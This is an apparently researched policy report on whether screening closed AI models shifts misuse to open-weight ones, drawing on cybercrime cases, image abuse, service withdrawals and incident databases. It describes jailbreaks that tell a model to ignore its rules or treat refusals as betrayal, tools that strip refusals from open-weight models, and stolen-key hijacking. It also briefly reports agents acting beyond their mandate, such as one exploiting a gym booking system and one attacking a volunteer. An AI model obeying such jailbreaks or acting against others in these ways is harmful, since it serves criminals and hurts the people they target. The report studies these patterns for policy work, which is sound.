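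Researchers at New York University built PromptLock, ransomware that ran on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, as an experiment. The security company ESET announced its discovery in August 2025, and it appeared to be criminal until the researchers explained that they had built it. PromptLock had no victims, but it showed that a small open-weight model can run such an attack.

Criminals can also buy chatbots that sellers advertise as having no limits. The research network GNET describes a market for "dark" language models, sold without safeguards or with illegal uses built in, such as making fake identity documents. Some of these chatbots use open-weight models, and others use closed ones. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold under the name WormGPT and found that one used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and the other used xAI's closed Grok with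 instructions to ignore its rules. In February 2026, Google reported that Xanthorox, which its seller had presented as a custom-built AI for hacking, relied on commercial products, including Google's Gemini.

| Case | Model | How criminals reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion of at least 17 organizations | Claude (closed) | Anthropic's service |
| Espionage against about 30 organizations | Claude (closed) | Anthropic's service |
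| PromptSteal | Qwen2.5-Coder (open) | Hugging Face's hosting service |
| One WormGPT chatbot | Mixtral (open) | Criminal seller |
| Another WormGPT chatbot | Grok (closed) | Criminal seller |
| Xanthorox | Gemini (closed) and other products | Criminal seller |

These cases cannot show what share of misuse involves each kind of model, because Anthropic and Google found several of them by examining use of their own services. A fraudster who writes emails with a private copy of Mixtral may never be detected, since the victim sees only the email. Open-weight models' share of AI-assisted cybercrime is therefore probably higher than the table suggests, though nobody knows by how much.

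The advantage of closed models in difficult attacks is also shrinking. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, in September 2026 and found that it wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, with its safety restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request. Known flaws are less dangerous than new ones because users may already have installed a fix. Even so, a criminal who could not have replaced Claude in 2025 might find a usable substitute now.

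### Stolen keys and hijacked servers

Criminals can use a strong model without an account in their own name by stealing someone else's access, which security researchers call LLMjacking. They may find an API key, the secret code that lets a customer's software use a model, in a file that a programmer accidentally made public. Or they may find a company's own model server that anyone on the internet can reach.

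In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec caught a hacking operation with a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The operators took the decoy for a real model and sent it their full instructions (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*). The instructions told the model to find new targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The model could take up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval.

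The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests. Most were searches for usable models, attempts to use stolen keys, or probes for exposed configuration files, so the total should not be read as a count of attacks. Symantec ran none of the instructions, so the case shows what the operators intended but not how often they succeeded.

People who steal access to AI services can also resell it. In early 2025 Microsoft described a group it calls Storm-2139, which had used customers' exposed login details to get into AI services, changed what those services would do, and sold access to others. The group gave its buyers instructions for making harmful content, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

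When criminals use a stolen key to resell access to a screened model on the gray market, a resulting attack can look as though an unscreened model caused it. The buyer sees a criminal brand, and the victim sees an attack from an unfamiliar server. The developer's records show requests from the account of the legitimate company whose key was stolen. An investigator may blame an open-weight model if they see only the criminal brand, or an honest customer if they see only the developer's records.

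Suppose, with invented numbers, that police trace 100 extortion cases to AI. In 60 cases the criminal used an ordinary account with a closed model, and in the other 40 a chatbot marketed to criminals. If police assume that all such chatbots run on open-weight models, they will attribute 40% of the cases to open weights. If the chatbots in 25 of those cases actually ran on closed models through stolen API keys, the correct figure is 15%. Stricter tests of open-weight models could not prevent those 25 cases, but better protection of keys might.

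It is less clear whether the 25 cases belong to the screened sector. A model reached with a stolen key usually still has its training to refuse harmful requests, so the operators Symantec caught had included a jailbreak, instructions meant to overcome refusals. The jailbreak described reading passwords and configuration files as ordinary development work and any refusal as a betrayal. But stolen access gets around identity checks and account bans, so the cases count as unscreened if the model's approval depended on those controls.

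Boko Haram's subscriptions are a milder example. Contacts outside Nigeria helped set up and manage the accounts, so the companies may never have had the real user's name or location. Such cases could explain some of the misuse of mainstream chatbots that seems to have occurred despite customer checks.

Gray-market access may be a form of displacement when account bans drive criminals to it. It also attracts them because the owner of the key or server pays the bill. An operation that needs 100,000 steps could be expensive, so its operators might steal access even if no developer banned anyone. Symantec's findings do not separate these motives.

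### Sexual images of children and non-consenting adults

Image abuse is the clearest case of harm concentrated in modified open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that such models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. It cites the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to get it removed.

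The IWF's first large study, from 2023, examined one dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and confirmed that 2,978 were. The IWF warned that offenders can download everything they need and then make as many images as they like offline, where nobody can detect them.

All the conditions for large displacement are present here. The offenders are determined and have strong reasons to hide. Older and smaller image models are good enough for their purpose and can run on a home computer with a strong graphics card.

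Adapting a model to a particular person is also easy. It can take as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Will Hawkins and colleagues at the University of Oxford. They found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making images of identifiable people, ranging from celebrities to people with small followings on social media. Most were on Civitai, a website for sharing image models, and 96% depicted women. The variants had been downloaded almost 15 million times since late 2022, though the researchers could not see what people made with them.

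None of this proves that screening moved the harm. Capable open-weight image models have been public since 2022, almost as long as their closed competitors, so many offenders may never have used a closed service. To estimate displacement, researchers would need to know how many offenders would have used a closed service if it had allowed the misuse.

The images Grok produced in early 2026 suggest the number could be large. From late December, users of the social network X could ask Grok to undress or sexualize people in photographs, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group's definition of "sexualized" included people in underwear or swimwear, so many of the images were probably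 legal, and the total can't be compared with the IWF's count of criminal images.

Grok is a closed model, and its developer could have blocked these requests from the start. Many of the people who made them were probably not determined offenders. They used a button on a social network they already visited, and some might otherwise never have installed an image model or searched for a "nudify" app, a service that makes fake nude pictures. Weak limits on a popular closed service may therefore have led to harm that would not otherwise have occurred.

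Offenders can also combine AI tools. In January 2026 the IWF said it had found sexualized images of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark-web forum whose users claimed to have made them with Grok. One user had then used another company's AI tool to turn an image into material in the most serious legal category. A record with room for only one model would omit one of the two tools.

### Counting altered models

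The number of altered models online has grown quickly. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reported in May that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker, writing for the news site Transformer in November, put the number at more than 6,500 in July, including models tagged "uncensored" or "heretic". The "heretic" tag refers to Heretic, a free tool that removes refusals automatically.

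These figures measure how many models are available, not how many people use them. One altered model can also be counted several times, because people upload compressed versions of it for different computers. The count could therefore grow tenfold while the number of distinct models, or what they can do, grows much less.

Downloads are closer to a measure of use. According to the law firm Akerman, Heretic's developer reports that people have used the tool to make more than 3,500 altered models with a total of 13 million downloads, an average of about 3,700 per model. For comparison, *Open Technical Problems* reports more than three million downloads a month for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. At that rate, this one unaltered model would match the total for all the Heretic models in less than five months.

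One person or automated system may download the same file many times, so the number of downloads doesn't show how many people use a model. Suppose one download in 100 represents a distinct person and one person in 1,000 commits a crime with the model. The 13 million downloads would then mean 130 criminals. If both fractions were ten times higher, there would be 13,000. Nobody has published data that would rule out either figure.

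Altered models also have lawful uses in security work. Gizmodo reports that a Palo Alto startup called Abliteration openly sells a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards and advertises it for offensive cyber work and testing AI agents. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals just turns a model into "an answering machine".

How people advertise an altered model may be better evidence of its intended use than the alteration itself. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, and in October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 with "offensive cyber" in its name. Stokel-Walker found others still available a month later, including one whose creators say they tested it by generating working ransomware.

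## What happened when AI services were restricted or withdrawn

The closest thing to direct evidence of displacement in AI comes from services that people lost on a known date, because researchers can compare what users did before and after. They can't do this for GPT-6.1 Astra because the public never had access to it. Governments and companies have restricted several other AI services since 2023, though rarely because a model failed a safety test.

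### Italy's ChatGPT block

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the block in late April after OpenAI responded. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub to compare software developers in Italy with those in Austria and France. In the first two working days of the block, developers in Italy who listed an employer or other organization became about 50% less likely to publish a software release, but their release activity then recovered.

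That figure is fragile because only about 2.4% of these developers published a release on a given day, and broader measures of their output did not change significantly. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaced the paper, covers more than 36,000 developers and finds no significant overall effect on output. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days. But *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that productivity fell by 8.7% in the short run.

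The data on how people evaded the block are more relevant to displacement. Kreitmeir and Raschky used other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the block. On the first working day, searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points above that estimate on Google's 100-point scale. The gap faded over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges, which are hidden entry points to the Tor anonymity network, was about 9% higher that week, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.

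People who evaded the block this way were still using ChatGPT, so no harm moved to another model. Neither research team measured how many Italians switched to another AI model, waited or gave up. Few open-weight models could have replaced ChatGPT at the time.

### When a company retires a model

Most developers seem to stay with their supplier when it withdraws a model. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) examined code changes in public GitHub projects that had relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Among 2,236 changes that named a replacement, 8% switched to another company and 16% added a second company alongside the first. Most of the others moved to a newer model from the same company. Developers who reported that their software had broken were no more likely than others to switch companies.

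Many developers reacted late. Kim estimates that 82% of the changes came after the shutdown date, so a study covering only the first week would miss most of them.

These were ordinary retirements, usually with an obvious successor, and the data leave out abandoned projects. The 8% is therefore a reasonable guide to how a business might react if screening replaced its model with a safer one. It is not much use for predicting what a fraudster would do, because the safer model would probably refuse the fraudster's requests.

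### Fable 5

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, it had no equally capable model to offer the public. It had released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, apparently because someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable Fable 5 for every customer to comply. Its other public models stayed available, and Fable 5 returned at the start of July.

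Z.ai launched its open-weight GLM-5.2 within days of the shutdown. *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reported that businesses were reassessing their dependence on American technology, but gave no figures for how many switched. The best available figures come from *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a commentary that used OpenRouter traffic data.

| Week in June 2026 | Total tokens | Anthropic's share | GLM's share |
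|---|---|---|---|
| June 2–8 | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 0% |
| June 9–15 | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 0% |
| June 16–22 | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 4.7% |
| June 23–29 | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 6.7% |

The commentary concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost. This looks like displacement from a closed model to an open-weight one, but the daily figures make that doubtful. They show that GLM-5.1, an older model not counted in the table's zeros, was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day. On Monday, June 15, the first working day without Fable 5, it handled only 50 billion. GLM traffic jumped the next day, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. Some customers may have been waiting for a good substitute, but a cheap new model would probably have attracted traffic anyway.

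Anthropic's lost share could also explain at most half of GLM's traffic in the last week of June. Anthropic would have handled about 1 trillion more tokens that week if it had kept its 20.7% share, and GLM handled more than 2 trillion. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports a longer trend, in which the volume of Chinese models on the service rose sevenfold between March and August.

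Some customers may have left for another screened model. *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (Mehta, 2026) reported that Anthropic, having brought Fable 5 back, planned to charge subscribers separately for it from July 8. Anthropic then postponed the change. On July 12, Willison wrote that OpenAI was winning users because of this uncertainty. That is one observer's impression, and customers who moved to OpenAI would not count as displacement because its models are also screened. Nobody appears to have measured whether misuse rose or fell while Fable 5 was unavailable.

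### Chatbots that people were attached to

Losing a chatbot can matter much more to someone who treats it as a friend. In October 2025, Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, announced it would end open-ended conversations for people under 18. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) reports that the company faced lawsuits over alleged harm to children. The ban took effect by November 25, but minors could still use other features, such as making videos and stories.

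Some minors probably kept chatting, since *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the site's age limits as weakly enforced and easy to evade with a false age. The evidence about those who lost access is only anecdotal. One self-described teenager, quoted in *Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat*, was angry about the ban but hoped that "my addiction might be over finally". *Technically Love* (2026) reports that Reddit users complained about the limits of companion apps and asked for alternatives.

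*What Parents Can See* (2026) counted the services that teenagers named on Reddit. Among posts that named at least one, 62% mentioned Character.AI and under 3% mentioned Janitor AI, a rival. Researchers would need to make this count both before and after the ban to show whether teenagers switched services.

Researchers have better data on distress. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) identified 30 occasions when a company changed or ended an AI companion, half of them for safety or regulatory reasons. For 19 of the 30, the researchers analyzed about seven million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after. Their model estimated any sudden jump in distress and any change in its trend, using three unrelated forums to account for wider shifts in mood.

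On average, expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts increased immediately. The results describe the language of forum posts and do not show how many people became ill, since upset users may simply have posted more. But they suggest that a safety restriction can itself hurt people who neither evade it nor switch to another AI system, a harm the displacement ratio leaves out.

Some users who are attached to an AI companion move to another service when they lose access to it. Do and colleagues cite a study of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, in which people tried to recreate their companion elsewhere. Most had no harmful purpose, but they resembled determined misusers in how hard they looked for a substitute. If the attachment itself harms a user, switching to a less careful service could make the harm worse.

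GPT-4o had a similar following. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, restored it after protests, and retired it on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI removed GPT-4o as part of a product upgrade, although it had described the replacement as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Of the 57,419 that were clear enough to classify, only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives, which included using an older version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's service for developers. This figure doesn't measure the share of users who switched, because people who had quietly switched had little reason to post under the campaign's hashtag, and those who stayed in the campaign posted about ten times each.

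### Deepfake sites and shared image models

Closures of sexual deepfake sites are closer to the misuse cases, because many of their users want what a screened service refuses. MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for such videos, shut down in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off. It had also run a forum where people learned to make the videos or paid others to make them. Nobody appears to have published data on whether its users moved to other sites, so claims that they gave up or regrouped elsewhere are guesses.

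In May 2025, Civitai banned models made to imitate real people, under pressure from payment companies. By July, users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to the technology news site 404 Media. That is about a seventh of the almost 35,000 such models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted earlier, mostly on Civitai, but the fraction is only a rough guide because the two counts used different methods.

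The fraction may understate how much use continued, because people could keep using models they had already downloaded, and the most popular models may have been the first to reappear. But casual users who no longer come across such models on a large public site may never look for them. Download figures from both sites, before and after the ban, would help separate these effects.

### Banned online communities

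Social media research has much better data on where people go after a ban. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two communities that Reddit had banned, r/The_Donald and r/Incels. After moving to their own websites, both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers. But signs of toxicity and radicalization increased in the group from r/The_Donald. The evidence for a similar increase was much weaker for r/Incels.

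A smaller but more extreme group can do less harm in total. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts a day, 10% of them hateful, and after a ban its replacement has 500 posts a day, 15% of them hateful. Hateful posts fall from 100 to 75 a day, so the displacement ratio is 75%. It would exceed 100% only if more than a fifth of the posts on the new site were hateful.

Researchers need to follow people after they leave a service. An earlier study, *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017), examined Reddit's 2015 ban of two hateful forums. Many members left Reddit, and those who stayed reduced their use of hate speech by at least 80%. The ban clearly worked for Reddit, but the study did not measure what the departing members posted elsewhere.

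Displacement was much larger when people could switch to existing, similar sites. Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, went offline for several weeks in early 2021 after other companies stopped providing it with services. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tracked the browsing of a large panel of Americans and found that Parler's users became 11 to 16 percentage points more likely to visit another fringe network on a given day. Their overall use of such networks did not fall, so the displacement ratio, measured by activity, was around 100%.

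AI misuse is probably more like the Parler case, since other models are already available and someone who wants scam messages can switch without needing friends to move too. Many members of banned forums gave up, perhaps because they lost their audience.

### What a convincing study would need

None of the AI cases provides a displacement ratio. To estimate one, researchers would need a comparison group, data from both the screened and unscreened sectors, and a measure of harm. Suppose that a developer begins to refuse certain requests in country A, but not yet in a similar country B. The numbers of harmful incidents here are invented:

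| Country and sector | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, screened | 100 | 50 | −50 |
| A, unscreened | 40 | 70 | +30 |
| B, screened | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| B, unscreened | 40 | 55 | +15 |

Harm was also rising in country B. Measured against that trend, the screened sector in country A had 60 fewer incidents than it would otherwise have had, and the unscreened sector had 15 more, so the displacement ratio is 15/60, or 25%. Country A's figures alone would give 30/50, or 60%, because they don't account for the rise that would have happened anyway. This calculation assumes that both countries would have followed the same trend without the new refusals. Researchers can test that assumption only indirectly, by checking whether the trends matched before the refusals began.

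Data on the use of unscreened models are the hardest to get. A gateway such as OpenRouter could check whether accounts that get more refusals from closed models start sending more requests to open-weight ones. Its data would miss people who download a model and run it privately, so researchers would also need surveys or download records. They should follow users for years as well as weeks, because the harm from OxyContin's reformulation seems to have grown long afterward.

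Researchers can estimate the net effect even if they don't know which model caused each incident. In the example, total incidents fell by 20 in country A and rose by 25 in country B, so the new refusals prevented 45. But this method works only when AI is involved in a large share of the harm. If AI played a role in 5% of fraud and screening halved that part, total fraud would fall by only 2.5% even with no displacement, and ordinary monthly variation could easily hide the change. AI-generated sexual images would make a better test because every case involves AI.

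Developers could make such studies much easier by introducing new safeguards in some countries a few months before others. That would leave some people unprotected for longer, so it is hard to justify for the most dangerous capabilities. It seems more reasonable for milder harms, especially where a developer already plans a gradual rollout.

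## What AI incident statistics can and cannot show

Without studies like this, public collections of AI incidents are the obvious place to look for displacement. But their entries depend on what journalists, companies and victims report, and they seldom make clear whether anyone had tested or modified the model. A rise in unscreened models' share of the entries after a leading company tightened its tests would therefore not be enough to establish displacement.

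### How the main collections work

Members of the public and experts submit news reports to the AI Incident Database, and its editors combine reports about the same event into one entry. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, a summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, reports that the database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The incidents range from robotaxi crashes to invented quotations in court filings, so many of them are unrelated to the models that developers screen.

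Editors often add events to the database long after they happened. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries added from May through July 2026. More than 40 describe events from before 2026, most of them from 2025, so the total for a year can keep growing after the year ends. At least 15 entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton, an editor at the database, had noticed reports of fake election videos there and searched the local press for earlier cases. He warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs in a country or involves a particular company.

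The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated collection. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles into events, and language models check about 1,000 AI-related events a day. The models keep events that involved actual harm (incidents) and those that could plausibly have led to harm (hazards). The page puts the number kept at about 10 a day in one place and about 30 in another. The lower figure fits better with the monthly average of just over 300 in Help Net Security's summary. The monitor is likely to record articles that appear more than four days after an event as a separate event, so a scandal that stays in the news can count more than once.

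The third collection, MIT's AI Incident Tracker, uses a language model to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of harm and severity. Because the tracker gathers no incidents of its own, finding the same trend in both is not independent confirmation. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes 1,600 classified incidents and cautions that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable.

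The tracker's results help little in comparing screened and unscreened models. Nearly half of the incidents have no known developer, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Alleged Developers*. OpenAI has the largest share among the named developers, at 14%, followed by Meta at 10%. Those percentages cover only incidents involving the ten most frequently reported developers, and "unknown" is probably counted as one of the ten. If so, OpenAI accounts for roughly a quarter of the incidents whose developer is known.

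MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* classes only 2% of incidents as pre-deployment. That figure comes from an older version of the tracker, which covers all kinds of AI. Deliberate misuse, mostly fraud and scams, is the largest category and made up 57% of the incidents reported in 2025. Among incidents in which agents acted on their own, the share from testing must be far higher than 2%. Most of the detailed cases of agents attacking outsiders came from tests, and AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers*, a page of more recent entries, includes OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and three of Anthropic's test incidents.

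### MIT's test of automated classification

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small check of how well language models classify incidents. Two reviewers independently classified ten incidents in five ways, then discussed their differences and agreed on answers. The researchers compared eight models' classifications with those answers.

The reviewers often disagreed at first. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, they scored 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the EU risk level. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on all five classifications.

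This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the researchers improved the model's instructions using the same ten incidents they then scored it on. It may do worse on new ones. They plan a larger study and will set aside, for later checks, some incidents that human reviewers have classified.

The models did well on a group of questions about causes, including whether the harm arose before or after deployment. But if only 2% of incidents are pre-deployment, a random sample of ten has an 82% chance of containing none, so the check provides little evidence of whether the models can recognize such cases. It also did not test whether they identify the developer correctly, which matters more for measuring displacement.

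### Famous companies and unknown tools

Incidents with leading closed models are probably more likely to enter the record than equally harmful incidents with little-known models. An attack involving ChatGPT makes a better news story than one involving an obscure fine-tuned model, because readers recognize the name and a well-known company can answer questions or face a lawsuit. The database's entry on the school stabbing in Pirkkala, for example, names ChatGPT in its title.

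Press attention also changes over time. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Atherton attributes part of the rise in incidents to closer media scrutiny. On the monitor's website, OECD (2025) notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, although they seem to be getting more attention. Neither trend measures risk. Counts can rise because more people use AI, and the share can fall because newspapers print more stories about AI companies' profits. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that relative coverage of some has grown while coverage of others has declined. If reporters lose interest in a harm that mostly involves open-weight models, the open-weight share of recorded incidents will fall even if the harm continues.

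Many reports do not identify the AI tool. Atherton told Booth that when scams spread on Facebook or Instagram, the press connects Meta with them but does not report which tools the scammers used. Meta may therefore rank high among the named developers partly because scams appear on its platforms. The AI Incident Database lists such cases under a placeholder, "unknown generative AI tools". One example is an investment scam that used a fake video of Guernsey's chief minister.

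When the tool used in many incidents is unknown, the share involving open-weight models is uncertain. Suppose a hypothetical collection has 100 incidents. The tool is unknown in 48, and 10 of the other 52 involved open-weight models. Open-weight models then account for 19% of the identified cases, but their share of all cases could be anywhere from 10% to 58%. That share is probably above 19%, because no developer keeps records of what people do with downloaded models.

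Some incidents involve more than one developer. In one, an agent exploited a gym's booking system to take another person's place on a waiting list. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, through the open-source program OpenClaw, so the database lists OpenClaw's creator as a developer. Counting incidents by whether the software is open would classify this one differently from counting by whether the model is open.

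The number of incidents also depends on how editors divide events. The AI Incident Database has separate entries for three of Anthropic's test incidents, but only one for OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which involved many agents. The 19 unsanctioned actions in the British cyber test, which involved models from both companies, also share one entry. These decisions are sensible, but they make entry counts a poor way to compare Anthropic with OpenAI, let alone closed models with open ones.

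### Who has to report incidents

Legal reporting duties could make the record more complete but also less balanced. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the EU's AI Act has a similar duty for the most capable general-purpose models. Booth notes that both laws cover only the most serious or safety-critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter reporting deadline than California's.

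| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Developers of frontier models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
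| Open-weight models | No general exemption | No general exemption | No exemption from this duty for models with systemic risk |
| People who modify a model | Usually no duty | Usually no duty | A duty if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute |

California's duty to report incidents covers any developer that trains a model above the computing threshold. The $500 million revenue threshold applies to other duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Few companies except the largest can afford to train a model above the computing threshold.

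California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers catastrophic harm and deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Most fraud would not qualify, and neither would an agent's blog post attacking a volunteer.

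All three laws can apply to a company that publishes an open-weight model, but the company has no logs of what happens when people run the model on their own computers. The same legal duty will therefore produce fewer reports about open-weight models than about closed ones, even if both cause equal harm.

The laws largely leave out people who modify models. Under the EU's guidelines, modifiers become responsible for reporting a model's incidents if they use more than a third of its original training compute, which can cost many millions of dollars. Someone who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model would almost never meet that threshold, and a startup that fine-tunes one for office work usually wouldn't either. Imposing a large developer's paperwork on every hobbyist would make little sense, but the exemption leaves a gap in the statistics similar to the one between approved and compounded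 drugs.

The public may also see little of what companies report. California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish anonymized yearly summaries from 2027. Unless the summaries separate open-weight from closed models, outsiders will not be able to use them to study whether risk is moving from closed to open-weight models.

### How better reporting can hide a change

The worked example from the discussion of theory shows how much a reporting duty could distort the record. In that example, screening cuts incidents in the screened sector from 1,400 a year to 350, while incidents in the unscreened sector stay at 600. Suppose that before screening, people reported 10% of incidents in the screened sector and 5% in the unscreened one. A new law then raises reporting in the screened sector to 40%.

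| Situation | True incidents: screened | True incidents: unscreened | Recorded: screened | Recorded: unscreened | True unscreened share | Recorded unscreened share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,400 | 600 | 140 | 30 | 30% | 18% |
| After, nobody moves | 350 | 600 | 140 | 30 | 63% | 18% |
| After, high-risk users move | 100 | 1,600 | 40 | 80 | 94% | 67% |

If nobody moves, the record contains 140 screened and 30 unscreened incidents both times. Someone who relied on it would conclude that screening had achieved nothing, when it had cut total harm by more than half. They would also miss the shift in composition, because the recorded unscreened share stays at 18% while the true share rises from 30% to 63%.

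The last row uses the earlier case in which high-risk users take 100 million agent-hours to unscreened models. Their move raises true incidents from 950 to 1,700. Recorded incidents nevertheless fall from 170 to 120, because the harm has moved to a sector where people rarely report it.

Researchers could correct the figures if they knew the reporting rates. In the second row, dividing 140 by 40% gives 350, and dividing 30 by 5% gives 600. But a small error in the lower rate changes the estimate a lot. If researchers guessed that people report 10% of unscreened incidents, they would estimate 300 such incidents and an unscreened share of 46%. A guess of 2% would give 1,500 incidents and a share of 81%.

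Low reporting distorts the record less if the reporting rate stays constant. Without the new law, and if nobody moved, the record would change from 140 and 30 to 35 and 30. The number of unscreened incidents for each screened one would rise fourfold, as in the true figures. The recorded share would still be too low, but the direction and relative size of the change would be right. Researchers should therefore be especially suspicious of a trend that begins when a law takes effect, a company starts publishing its incidents, or a database changes its methods.

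### How much people use open-weight models

Even a complete count of incidents would not show which models are more dangerous unless we also knew how much each model was used. The study of scheming incidents on X lacked this usage data, and the large databases lack it too. The available measures of open-weight use give very different estimates.

Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the first edition of Mozilla's report, which put open models at 20% of token volume and 4% of revenue. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) shows a much larger open-weight share on its gateway by July, and Kitson gives a still higher figure for August. A developer survey that Mozilla published with SlashData instead measured whether people use open models at all.

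| Measure | Open-weight share |
|---|---|
| Spending on Vercel's gateway, July 2026 | 9% |
| Token volume in Mozilla's first edition | 20% |
| Tokens on Vercel's gateway, July 2026 | 36% |
| Tokens on Vercel's gateway, August 2026 | 56% |
| Surveyed developers who use open models | 79% |

In the same survey, 71% of developers used closed models and half used both kinds, so the 79% does not mean that open models account for most usage.

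The same incident data can lead to opposite conclusions about safety, depending on how analysts measure the amount of work models do. Suppose half of all incidents come from open-weight models. If those models do 20% of the work, their incident rate is four times that of closed models. If they do 56%, their rate is about a fifth lower than that of closed models.

Tokens are also an imperfect measure of work. On Vercel's gateway, Moonshot's Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor because customers gave it longer tasks. Longer tasks may give an agent more chances to misbehave, but probably not twelve times as many. Agent-hours or completed tasks would be better measures for coercion, and the number of images would be better for image abuse.

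Models' shares of usage can change within weeks. In early December 2026, one DeepSeek model processed more than half of the tokens handled by the ten most-used models in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, even after its volume had fallen by 28% in a week. The volume of Tencent's Hy4 Flash had fallen by 65%. Dividing a year's incidents by one month's usage could therefore give a badly misleading incident rate.

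A model's country of origin is a poor proxy for whether its weights are open. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models handled 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens in the week to November 22, or 53%. That share doesn't measure open-weight use, because some open-weight models are American, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and Chinese companies can keep models closed.

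Gateway figures also miss a lot of use. Vercel's open-weight share counts only four companies that serve their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. An altered model on someone's home computer sends nothing through a gateway, so it appears in neither the volume nor the spending figures. The figures miss many harmless uses too. Mozilla mentions farmers in East Africa who identify diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

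Customized models are another large gap. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models its customers have customized. OpenRouter, the best-known gateway, handled about 30 trillion a day across all its models in the November week, so the customized models on Fireworks alone may process more text. Most of this use is probably ordinary business, but it counts as unscreened unless someone has tested the customized version.

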